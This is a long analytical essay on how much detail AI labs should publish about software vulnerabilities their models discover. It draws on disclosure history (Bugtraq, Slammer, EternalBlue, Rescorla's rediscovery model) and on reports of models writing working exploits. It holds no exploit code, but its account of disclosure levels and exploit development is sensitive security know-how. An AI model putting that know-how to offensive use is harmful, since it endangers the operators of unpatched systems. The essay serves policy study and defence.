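# How much detail AI labs should publish about the exploits their models discover

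## What can be disclosed about a vulnerability, and who can use it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about such flaws. Usually whoever can repair the flaw hears first and the public hears later. Security researchers have argued since the 1990s over how much to disclose and how soon, because details that help people repair a flaw can also help attackers exploit it.

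Decisions about disclosure matter more now that AI models find flaws in large numbers. Between November 2025 and early November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read and reuse). To its knowledge, the projects had fixed 629 of them. AI labs therefore have to decide what to publish about thousands of unrepaired flaws. They also publish capability reports, which describe what a model can do, and attackers may learn from these even when they include no particular flaw.

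### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Suppose a free software library, a component that programmers build into other programs, opens picture files. The library is called Lantern, and several phones, a photo website and a hospital's scanning system all contain it. A researcher notices that Lantern does not check the size stated in a picture file. A file with a false size can make Lantern write beyond the memory set aside for the picture, which may let the sender take over the program that opened it.

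The researcher who discovers a vulnerability is called the finder. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the standard stages after discovery as reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

The finder first reports the flaw privately to Lantern's maintainer, the person, project or company responsible for fixing the software. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the report includes the flaw's impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the fault or a proof of concept, meaning code or input that shows a vulnerability is real, often without doing harm. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with four partner agencies, suggests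 acknowledging a report within two or three business days. The next steps take longer, because the maintainer has to reproduce the fault, decide whether it is a security problem or an ordinary bug, and write and test a fix. Until users can get that fix, the flaw is a zero-day, and those who know of it normally observe an embargo, an agreement not to make it public.

The phone makers are distributors, which means they pass Lantern on inside their own products. They want early notice so that their updates are ready on the same day as the maintainer's. But every extra party can leak, and CISA warns that leaks, even accidental ones, are more likely when an embargo has many participants. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that hunts for flaws in widely used software, declines by default to share its reports with third parties, after seeing both leaks and slower fixes. If many companies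 are affected, or the maintainer never answers, the finder can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that passes information between the parties. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, has done this work since 1988.

Six weeks after the report, say, Lantern's maintainer releases the fix together with a public advisory. Readers of advisories meet the same few labels again and again:

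- A CVE ID, as defined in the CVE Program's *Terminology*, is a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw.
- A GitHub security advisory is a notice that a maintainer drafts privately on GitHub, a site that hosts much open-source code, and publishes once a fix exists; according to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, the site may then alert affected projects automatically.
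- A severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw from 0 to 10, with "critical" starting at 9.0 in the version 3 bands of NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database.

A vulnerability's identifier reveals little by itself. SC Media likens it to a pointer to fuller accounts elsewhere, with no steps for fixing or exploiting the vulnerability. Severity scores are judgements, and assessors can disagree, so Anthropic's *About this dashboard* distinguishes the model's severity rating from those of an outside firm and the maintainer.

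A released fix protects nobody until an operator installs it. Operators, which CERT/CC calls deployers, run the software; here they are the photo website and the hospital. The website might update within the hour. The hospital's scanner might need new firmware or even replacement, and CERT/CC expects neither to happen quickly in embedded devices, if at all. During the patch gap, the time between release and installation, an attacker has a public notice, a fix to study and many unprotected machines to target. The attacker may not have needed the notice, because a second party can independently find the same vulnerability at any time. This is called rediscovery, and it is CISA's reason for doubting that long embargoes reduce risk.

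### How much to reveal

The finder and the maintainer could have told the public about Lantern at any of several levels of detail. Each row below adds to the one above it.

| Level of detail | In the Lantern case | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | A serious flaw in some picture library | Time to keep staff free for an update | A hint that a search may pay off |
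| The product | Lantern, with the affected versions | A way to check for it, and to isolate or switch off exposed systems | A target, and a way to list victims |
| Type and location | A memory error in the code that reads a file's size | A stopgap, such as refusing some files, and an idea of what to watch for | A search through a few hundred lines in place of the whole library |
| The cause | Lantern never checks the stated size | A test of whether the fix is complete, and a pattern to look for in other code | Most of what it takes to trigger the flaw, and the same pattern |
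| A proof of concept | A file that makes Lantern crash | A test of the fix on real systems, and a sample for detection tools | A starting point that already reaches the flaw |
| A working exploit | A file that takes over the program | Evidence of the real danger, and a rehearsal for other defences | A finished tool that needs little skill |

An exploit, in the last row, is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to cause a chosen effect.

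Installing updates takes effort, and operators put it off unless given a good reason, so CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* recommends at least a brief description of the flaw in the notes to every fix. A silent fix, released with no mention of the vulnerability, reaches far fewer machines and hides little from attackers. Google Project Zero regards a public change to source code as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when it isn't marked as a security fix, because attackers study such changes and quickly work out the details. So once Lantern's fix is out, a capable attacker can recover the flaw's type, location and cause from it. Leaving these details out of the advisory mostly keeps them from the hospital's administrators, who have no time to analyze the patch.

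The dispute at the top of the table is over how much a hint helps an attacker. Project Zero holds that announcing only that a vulnerability exists gives an attacker nothing materially useful, since all sufficiently complex software contains vulnerabilities. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's contrary argument that AI agents can turn publicly available clues into working exploits.

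Project Zero publishes proofs of concept, arguing that almost none of them work as attacks without substantial further development. A modern attack often chains several flaws together, and a typical Project Zero report covers one flaw. Anyone able to build the rest of the chain could usually have built a similar one from other flaws. Less able attackers wait for a flaw that needs only a little extra work, or for someone to leak a complete exploit. Project Zero accepts that attackers may quickly reuse a full chain if one is published.

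That reasoning depends on skilled labour being scarce, and Project Zero last revised it in July 2025. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the economist Mosk (2026) reports that nine months later Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that needs only a short instruction and access to a program to produce a report with a working exploit. An attacker with such a model could move down several rows of the table without doing the work that used to separate them, though how far would depend on the model. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a paper named after critical flaws in the PHP programming language, cites benchmarks in which detecting a flaw, writing a proof of concept, reproducing the fault and patching it are distinct abilities, so a model that is good at one may not be good at another.

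### The method of discovery

How the finder discovered the flaw is a separate level of detail. When the finder is a model, this level includes the prompts (the instructions it was given), the tools it could use, and the cost. Knowledge of Lantern's flaw becomes less useful as operators install the fix, but the method used to find it may also work on other libraries.

Labs do publish methods. When Anthropic announced more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities, it also described the set-up, a simulated computer holding current versions of open-source projects, with ordinary utilities and analysis tools such as debuggers. A maintainer can copy this set-up to check a project's own code, and an attacker can copy it to look for vulnerabilities to exploit. The description probably added little for competent attackers, who would have tried something similar anyway. It was likely more useful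 to them to learn that such a simple set-up works, which a lab reveals whenever it announces its results.

Cost matters for the same reason. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time each, reviewing them came to $128,000, before anyone had fixed anything. Finding vulnerabilities also takes less expertise than it used to. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, November 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in a plugin for the website software WordPress in six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the plugin. One plugin is weak evidence about a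 well-defended browser or operating system, but it suggests that keeping the basic method secret has little value now.

### Full, coordinated and non-disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing all technical details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Non-disclosure means keeping a vulnerability secret from both the software's maintainer and the public. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* describes these as two extremes and cites research at Carnegie Mellon that found neither was best for society. Coordinated disclosure, formerly often called responsible disclosure, lies between them. The finder first tells the maintainer privately and publishes later, usually by a deadline. Project Zero's deadline was 90 days for years.

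Coordinated disclosure determines who is told about a vulnerability first, but it leaves much else open, including how much detail to publish, and the labs' policies differ. OpenAI does not commit to a strict timeline and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, though it may make exceptions in cases such as active attacks or an unresponsive maintainer. Anthropic sets deadlines and, according to *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, generally plans to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. Meanwhile, it posts hash commitments, which are fingerprints of its unpublished findings that reveal nothing useful but let anyone check the text against them later.

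Most versions of the norm don't let maintainers block publication indefinitely. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* accepts that a finder may publish if the maintainer has ignored them or asked them to wait too long. However, if a flaw endangers lives and there is no sign that attackers know of it, CERT/CC allows that a finder might withhold it until few vulnerable systems remain.

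### When the finder is a model

The most visible change is in the number of vulnerabilities found and disclosed. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Mosk compared large firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not, and found that access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities the firms disclosed.

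Human review has not kept up with the models' findings. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. But Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings, nearly two thirds of everything it reported, without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. It warns that these may include false positives. Maintainers then have to sort the real flaws from the false ones, which Stenberg estimates takes hours to days per report, and longer for the better reports. He ended curl's payments for reported flaws in February 2026, after receiving many invented ones. The reports have since become good, and curl continues to receive them.

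Many vulnerability reports are duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. If two well-meaning researchers can find the same flaw that way, an attacker can too, and an embargo then protects less than it used to. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, a former lead of the Go programming language's security team, argues that finders used to offer maintainers two scarce things, insight and confidentiality, and that neither is scarce once anyone can run a model. He adds that attackers probably face the same bottleneck as defenders in working out which findings are real. This seems to understate the defenders' disadvantage, because an attacker can stop at the first finding that works, while a maintainer has to get through the whole list.

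Unlike the traditional finder, a lab also has a product to sell. OpenAI credits its discoveries to Aardvark, its own security agent, and every flaw credited to a lab's model advertises that model. The advertisement may be accurate, but the lab gains from impressive numbers and dramatic exploits whether or not they help anyone install a fix. The lab also decides who may use the tool. Anthropic chose the firms that received Mythos Preview, and independent researchers had to use weaker public models.

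CERT/CC boils the finder's decision down to how much information to release, to whom, and when. With one more question, about the result, the same list serves for judging a disclosure afterwards:

- What did the finder reveal, down to which level of detail, and did that include the method?
- Who received it: the maintainer alone, a circle of distributors, or everyone?
- When did they receive it, relative to the fix and to its installation by operators?
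- What followed, in repairs and in attacks?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because someone who attacks after publication may have found the flaw independently, and when no attack happens, there is no record of what prevented it.

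## Bugtraq and the Slammer worm: the case for and against full disclosure

Locksmiths debated whether to publish security flaws long before programmers did, using much the same arguments. Around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851, the American lock salesman Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London and set out to discredit Britain's two most respected locks. One was the Bramah lock, which its makers had boasted about for 67 years. According to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*, Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days. The makers complained that he had used excessive force, but the arbitrators found that the original key still worked.

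Some people worried that discussing lock-picking openly would teach dishonesty. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) called this a fallacy, since "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than honest people could teach them. Its editor, Tomlinson, also printed letters from leading lockmakers on what they had improved since the Exhibition. George Price was more concerned. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, he wrote that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained Hobbs's method nearly twenty years earlier, but that fortunately very few people knew this. He said that by using the method in public, Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided they had the right tools and enough dexterity.

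The debate over disclosure returned in January 2003 with the work of Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs who had begun studying mechanical locks the year before. Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, describes how he rediscovered a weakness in most master-keyed locks. Schwartz (2003) reported in the *New York Times* that the weakness let anyone with one ordinary key to a building make a copy of the master key. Angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze that everyone already knew this. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, said the technique was more than a hundred years old and was taught in trade courses. However, secrecy seemed to have kept the weakness mainly from the people who relied on the locks. On the other hand, a story on the front page of the business section must have informed some burglars too, and an office building's locks can't be fixed with a software update.

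### Slow vendors and an open mailing list

In its early years, CERT/CC checked each report of a software flaw, alerted the vendor (the company that sells the software), and published the details only once a fix was available. The standard account of what went wrong comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Schneier (2001), in his monthly newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, says vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT/CC would stay silent for as long as they did nothing, which was sometimes years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or smeared those who had announced that a flaw existed, even without giving details.

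On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list on which anyone could describe a flaw. Goerzen and Coleman explain in *From subversives to CEOs* that the list had no moderator at first, so nobody removed dangerous details before readers saw them. CERT/CC's advisories were vaguer. The first archived post was about one of them, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the sender for giving exactly the information he wanted without the "legal noise". Readers wrote in from NASA addresses and hackers' private domains, and some of the hackers wrote attack code. Chasin began moderating the list in June 1995, complaining of noise.

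Opponents of full disclosure thought that publishing flaws to make vendors act was close to extortion. Microsoft faced more of this pressure than any other company. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Windows NT. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw and only showed the importance of protecting administrator accounts. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft went on to hire some of the hackers who had pressured it. Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' campaign with much of this change, though the destructive worms of 2001 presumably helped.

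### Schneier against Culp

A worm is a program that copies itself from one vulnerable computer to the next without anyone's help. In October 2001, after a year of damaging worms, Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, condemned Bugtraq's practice of full disclosure. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) defined "information anarchy" as deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws, without regard for how people may use them. Schneier published his essay the following month as a reply.

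Schneier bases his reasoning on what he calls the window of exposure, which is the area under a curve showing the danger from a flaw over time, from its discovery until the last computer has the fix. The aim of any disclosure policy is to make that area small. Publication raises the curve because more people know of the flaw, but it also shortens the curve if it hurries the vendor.

Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a secret flaw carries one unit of danger a month, and a vendor under no pressure takes 24 months to fix it, for a total of 24. If publication raises the danger to six units a month but brings a fix in three months, the total is 18 and publishing was the better choice. Schneier thinks that also releasing an easy attack tool raises the danger by orders of magnitude, because people with no skill can then attack. At 100 units a month, the total over three months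 is 300. These totals leave out the danger that remains after the fix, which Schneier concedes never falls to zero because many computers go unpatched.

His case for publishing rests on three claims about how people behave:

- Vendors fix flaws quickly only under public pressure. The pressure has to include code, because a vendor can dismiss a vague report as false and a technical one as theoretical. When Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law, Intel did call it theoretical.
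- Attackers often know already, sometimes for months or years before the vendor does. Silence then leaves only the defenders uninformed.
- Defenders need the details. Without them, users choose products blindly and researchers repeat each other's mistakes. Schneier also holds that only demonstration code can verify that a patch works.

Culp replied that Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda had all used flaws for which someone had published instructions. The worms used the same techniques as the instructions and, in some cases, the same file names and code. Vendors had issued patches as much as a year earlier, but few people had installed them, so publication had not scared users into acting either. He wrote that administrators can protect against a flaw without knowing how it works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

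Culp and Schneier agreed on more than the phrase "information anarchy" suggests. Once a patch existed, Culp wanted the public to know which products a flaw affected, what damage an attacker could do, and how to stop it. Schneier agreed that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also favoured giving vendors a few weeks' notice, and he opposed publishing flaws in systems like air traffic control that nobody could easily repair. They disagreed over whether to publish the cause of a flaw and a proof of concept, and over what to do when a vendor produces no fix. Culp's essay doesn't address that last case, and Schneier pointed out that Culp had asked researchers for silence without promising prompt repairs in return.

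### Slammer

Fifteen months after Culp's essay, another worm tested his argument. On 22 May 2002, David Litchfield, co-founder of the British firm NGSSoftware, had found several flaws in Microsoft's database program SQL Server while testing a German bank's defences. One was a memory error that let an outsider take control of the machine. Litchfield recalled in *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer* (2010) that he sent Microsoft a write-up and a working exploit, and that the company was "extremely responsive". It also agreed that he could speak about the flaws at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

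Microsoft released the patch in July. In August Litchfield gave his talk, demonstrated and published his code, and warned that the next big worm could exploit the flaw. Leyden (2003) reports in *Slammer* that Litchfield's firm explained the code again in a paper the following month. Publishing demonstration code was the part of full disclosure that Schneier defended and Culp opposed, though this case was not full disclosure in the strict sense because the patch came first.

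Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, about six months after the patch was released. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs its spread from traffic reaching monitored networks. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 machines in all. Code Red had infected more machines, over 359,000, but its numbers took 37 minutes to double. Slammer did its harm by flooding networks with copies of itself, though it carried no destructive instructions. The flooding led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble for an emergency call centre in Washington state. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, long after it had reached almost every vulnerable machine.

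Four days later, Litchfield (2003) wrote on Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his code as a template, and that he recognized his own coding choices in the worm. But he thought the author knew how to write such an exploit anyway and had saved perhaps 20 minutes by copying his. He still found it hard to say whether publishing had done more good than harm. He worried that a future worm might kill someone, and ended by writing, "for the moment I am undecided."

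Litchfield's figure of 20 minutes is the best available estimate of what the code contributed, but he had the most reason to want a low figure. Moore and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. They found two programming mistakes in the part of the worm that picked new targets, which Litchfield's demonstration did not cover. A programmer who made those mistakes may have needed the template more than Litchfield supposed. The estimate also covers only the time saved in writing the worm. An expert's public statement that this flaw suited a worm would also have helped an attacker choose it from the many patched that year.

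Litchfield changed his mind more than once afterwards. He said in eWeek's *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions* that more than 100 people had replied to his post, all asking him to keep publishing code, and that he would probably decide case by case, after a grace period. By 5 February 2003 he had concluded that demonstration code had a beneficial role and that his firm would keep publishing it. The replies are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they came from readers of a list devoted to disclosure. In eWeek's *Security Firm May Stay Mum* (2005), he was considering telling only the vendor about flaws. He said that organised crime had made the threat worse and that programmers who had not yet learned about this type of error never would.

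### How the three claims fared

Slammer gives little support to the idea that vendors move only when someone embarrasses them. Microsoft fixed the flaw in about two months on the strength of a private report. Perhaps nine years of Bugtraq had taught it to. But in that case the prospect of publication was enough, and a finder can keep that prospect alive with a deadline while publishing nothing. Schneier's history is a good argument for deadlines. It has less to say about demonstration code once a fix is out, except where the fix is bad. (Economists later measured whether publication speeds up repairs.)

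The people who wrote Slammer and the worms on Culp's list copied from public sources, which is some evidence that attackers don't already know what disclosure reveals. But worms are a skewed sample. People notice a worm within minutes, whereas someone using a private flaw tries to stay hidden, so the cases Schneier had in mind would rarely appear on a list like Culp's. None of the accounts of Slammer mentions an attack on the flaw before Litchfield's talk.

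Litchfield offered a different defence in February 2003. He argued, as Project Zero does today, that attackers could work out a flaw from its patch, and he thought thousands of people had the skill to do so in minutes. For the period after a fix, this is a better argument than Schneier's, and it did not come only from people defending code they had published. A year earlier, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal had warned vendors in a draft standard not to assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit. Still, as Price saw with the encyclopaedia, people have not necessarily found out everything they could, and publishing code gives everyone that knowledge at once.

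Some defenders do need the details. Litchfield listed makers of tools that detect attacks or scan for vulnerable machines, and administrators writing firewall rules. Seven of his correspondents had used demonstration code to win bigger security budgets. But Cooper (2005), in *Three Cheers for Disclosure*, doubted that many others did anything with it. Russ Cooper ran NTBugtraq, a mailing list for flaws in Microsoft's software, and had yet to see a subscriber applaud NGSSoftware's detailed notices. He believed that most administrators wait for a few specialists to turn the details into something usable. The lack of applause is weak evidence, but estimates of patching support his view. Litchfield guessed in 2010, from his firm's tests of clients' systems, that nine in ten SQL Servers lacked the patch before Slammer and one in ten after it. By that estimate, most servers stayed unpatched through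 five months of published code and a warning from the flaw's finder, and were patched only after an attack. Culp had made the same point about the earlier worms.

If only specialists need the details, they could be given only to specialists, but someone would have to choose who qualifies. In November 2001, Microsoft announced a coalition to limit disclosure, which Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, called an "information cartel" (SecurityFocus, 2001). *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that NGSSoftware stopped sending flaws to CERT/CC after learning that the centre had described six unpatched ones to paying sponsors. Full membership of the sponsoring alliance cost $25,000. A CERT/CC manager answered that the people who run critical systems are right to want a warning before attackers get one, and that the centre had stated the practice in its public policy for more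 than two years. Both points are fair, but anyone who runs an early-access scheme, as AI labs now do, has to answer the objection that the people left out are at risk too.

### The first compromises

Some of the people closest to the dispute had begun writing disclosure rules before Culp's essay or Slammer. In June 2000 a hacker known as rain forest puppy posted a policy for his own use. He was tired of vendors complaining that they "were never given a chance", he explains in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). He revised the policy in October after receiving more than 400 suggestions. CERT/CC gave up its open-ended secrecy the same month. Christey and Wysopal's draft came out of a conference that Microsoft held in November 2001, according to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*. The table adds the rule that NGSSoftware adopted after Slammer.

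| Policy | What the vendor must do | When the public hears | How much it hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy, version 2 (October 2000) | Reply within 5 working days, then report progress at least every 5 | Ideally together with the fix; after 5 working days of silence, whenever the finder chooses | The finder decides |
| CERT/CC (October 2000) | Fix the flaw within 45 days | After 45 days, fix or no fix, with exceptions | A description, never an exploit |
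| Christey and Wysopal (February 2002) | Acknowledge within 7 days; try to fix within 30, or give specific reasons | With the fix, or through a coordinator if the vendor misses its time | At the vendor's request, no sensitive details for up to 30 days after release |
| NGSSoftware (after Slammer) | Produce a patch | With the patch | Full details 90 days later |

RFPolicy penalizes vendors that don't communicate with the finder, but a vendor that keeps in touch can take as long as it reasonably needs. In *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, rain forest puppy (2000) thought the finder should publish all the details of a flaw. Withholding some would be futile, because once people know that the flaw exists, other researchers may find it and may be less considerate.

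CERT/CC instead set a 45-day deadline for publishing flaws, so a vendor could no longer stop publication by doing nothing. The deadline could move for flaws already under attack or for changes to basic standards. CERT/CC (2000) chose 45 days because large organisations would already find that tight, and because announcing flaws early for no reason might endanger the public. It refused to distribute exploits, arguing that far fewer people benefit from them than suffer from their misuse. In *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000), Levy called the policy "a step in the right direction". CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline.

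*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) went furthest in separating the announcement of a flaw from the release of its details. Customers were to install the fix during the grace period between the two, without first demanding a demonstration of the flaw. The draft also warned customers and vendors not to count on attackers staying ignorant in the meantime. Christey and Wysopal had submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Christey (2002) explained that December that they had withdrawn it because many of the task force's security advisers doubted that the task force should be regulating "human practices".

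A grace period helps only if people install the fix before it ends. NGSSoftware's 90-day grace period was three times the draft's maximum. If the firm had applied it to the SQL Server flaw, the period would have ended in October 2002, about three months before Slammer, and by Litchfield's guess most servers would still have been unpatched.

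## EternalBlue: what happens when an exploit is kept secret

For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept an exploit called EternalBlue without telling Microsoft about the flaw behind it, a memory error in the file-sharing service of Windows. EternalBlue let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the owner clicking on anything. Somebody stole the exploit, and on 14 April 2017 it was published by the Shadow Brokers, a group that had been releasing NSA tools since August 2016. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company.

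WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, appeared on 12 May. It spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and forced hospitals in England to turn patients away. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software, spread partly by using EternalBlue, and destroyed data at firms around the world. After the two attacks, Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* pointed out that a government that keeps a flaw for spying also leaves it open to everyone else.

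### Secrecy, theft and slow patching

The NSA's secrecy does not fully explain WannaCry, because Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the attack. By the time of NotPetya, the fix had been available for 105 days. Operators who had installed it were safe from WannaCry, but NotPetya needed only one unpatched machine in a network and could spread from there with stolen passwords. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and released a public fix for it only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

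The theft did so much damage because the thieves took a finished exploit, not just a description of the flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that professional developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. But Microsoft's patch had already shown capable attackers where the flaw was, so one of them might have built a worm by the summer without any leak.

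The harm done by the secrecy itself is harder to estimate. If the NSA had told Microsoft at the start, the fix would have been years old by 2017, and operators would have patched or retired many of the machines that WannaCry reached. But attackers could also have used the fix to locate the flaw years earlier, and a worm might have come then, as Slammer did six months after its patch. While the NSA kept the flaw secret, anyone else could have found it. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted five serious vulnerabilities in the leak and noted that someone else had already found and used one of them. It warns against reading much into that 20%, since nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its collection leaked.

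### How the US government decides

Several US agencies jointly decide whether to report a flaw or keep it, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. (An "equity" here is an agency's interest in the outcome.) In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a charter for the process with four groups of criteria:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to discover or acquire the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether users would install a fix.
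- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how useful the flaw is, and whether the agencies have another way to get what they want.
- Commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge came out.
- International partners: the same question about allies.

The charter assigns no weights to these criteria, so officials could agree on every answer and still disagree on the decision. Herr and colleagues stress the chance of rediscovery, since keeping a flaw secret is less risky if nobody else is likely to find it. The word "acquire" matters as much, because the people behind WannaCry did not have to discover the flaw themselves.

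### Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone

The best argument for non-disclosure is that attackers would learn of a flaw from the vendor's fix and announcement, then attack the many machines that still lacked the fix. Eric Rescorla made this argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), assuming that the vendor would publish both together. He considered a researcher who had no wish to exploit the flaw and had to decide whether to tell the vendor, so the argument does not depend on the flaw's value for spying.

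Call the cost of those public attacks P. If the researcher stays silent and an attacker later finds the flaw, users suffer some secret attacks first, at cost S, and then the public ones as well once the flaw comes out. If nobody finds it, silence costs nothing. With r as the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

r × (S + P) > P

Suppose the public attacks would cause 100 units of damage and the secret ones 20. Staying silent then leads to 120 units of damage with probability r, while reporting leads to 100 for certain, so reporting is better only if r is above 83%. This high threshold applies to coordinated disclosure as much as to full disclosure.

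Rescorla then tried to estimate r. If finders were using up a program's flaws, they should discover fewer new ones as the program ages. He dated 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government database and looked separately at four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He found little sign of a decline. On the assumptions most favourable to disclosure, people would find half of a program's flaws in about two and a half years, but the data also fitted a supply that never ran down. If flaws are that plentiful and people find them in random order, two people will seldom find the same one.

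He accepted that r could not be zero, since rediscoveries happen. But even if somebody would eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet at least delays the harm. He calculated that, with a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to be about 12% more harmful than discovery by a friendly researcher for reporting to be worthwhile. He doubted that the difference was that large, because attacks tend to reveal the flaw they use, by one estimate within about a month.

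This argument doesn't excuse the NSA. Rescorla's researcher does nothing with the flaw, whereas the NSA used EternalBlue against its targets and kept a tool that others could steal. For a flaw kept as a working tool, r has to include the chance of theft.

### Ozment's reply

The assumption of random order is the weak point. Ozment tested it in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft had credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities. After checking the finders' public reports and writing to them, Ozment confirmed that at least two people had independently found each of 14 flaws (7.7%) before the patch came out. He thought this was probably an undercount. Researchers use similar tools and look first at the parts of a program that matter most for security. When somebody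 describes a new type of error, many people look for it in the same popular products.

Ozment also re-examined whether flaws run out, using better records from the operating system OpenBSD. Two statistical models that fit the data on its 39 recorded flaws suggested that flaws do run out. He called this inconclusive, and a larger data set later showed a slower decline.

Ozment's 7.7% shows that rediscovery isn't negligible, but it doesn't meet Rescorla's condition. With r at 7.7%, reporting reduces harm only if the secret attacks would do twelve times as much damage as the public ones. The true r is higher, because Ozment's count stops at the patch and a secret flaw stays open for longer, but it would have to be much higher to meet the condition.

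A better answer to Rescorla is that P can fall. Rescorla himself wrote that automatic patching would make disclosure look more attractive. If quick updates cut P, the damage done by public attacks, from 100 to 5, and secret attacks still do 20, reporting is the better choice once r is above 20%. So the case for reporting is much stronger for a browser that updates itself than for a hospital scanner. Rescorla also saw that P would rise if attackers learned to turn patches into exploits faster, and AI models now help them do that.

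Who rediscovers a flaw also matters. Rescorla treated every rediscoverer as an attacker, which favours disclosure. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, instead bases a report's value on the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it.

### Measuring rediscovery

Two larger studies appeared in 2017. Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, covering 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They searched public sources to see which of the underlying flaws other people had since disclosed. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. When the researchers removed the disclosed flaws from the collection once a year,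 they removed a median of 5.76% each time.

These figures seem inconsistent. If a quarter of the exploits are gone in 18 months, the early loss is about 17% a year, three times the headline rate of 5.76%. Part of the explanation must be that the lifetimes come from only 127 of the exploits, a subset that leaves out flaws of uncertain status and those that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting code. The 5.76% is also a median over years that differed widely, so it is best treated as a low estimate, even for this group.

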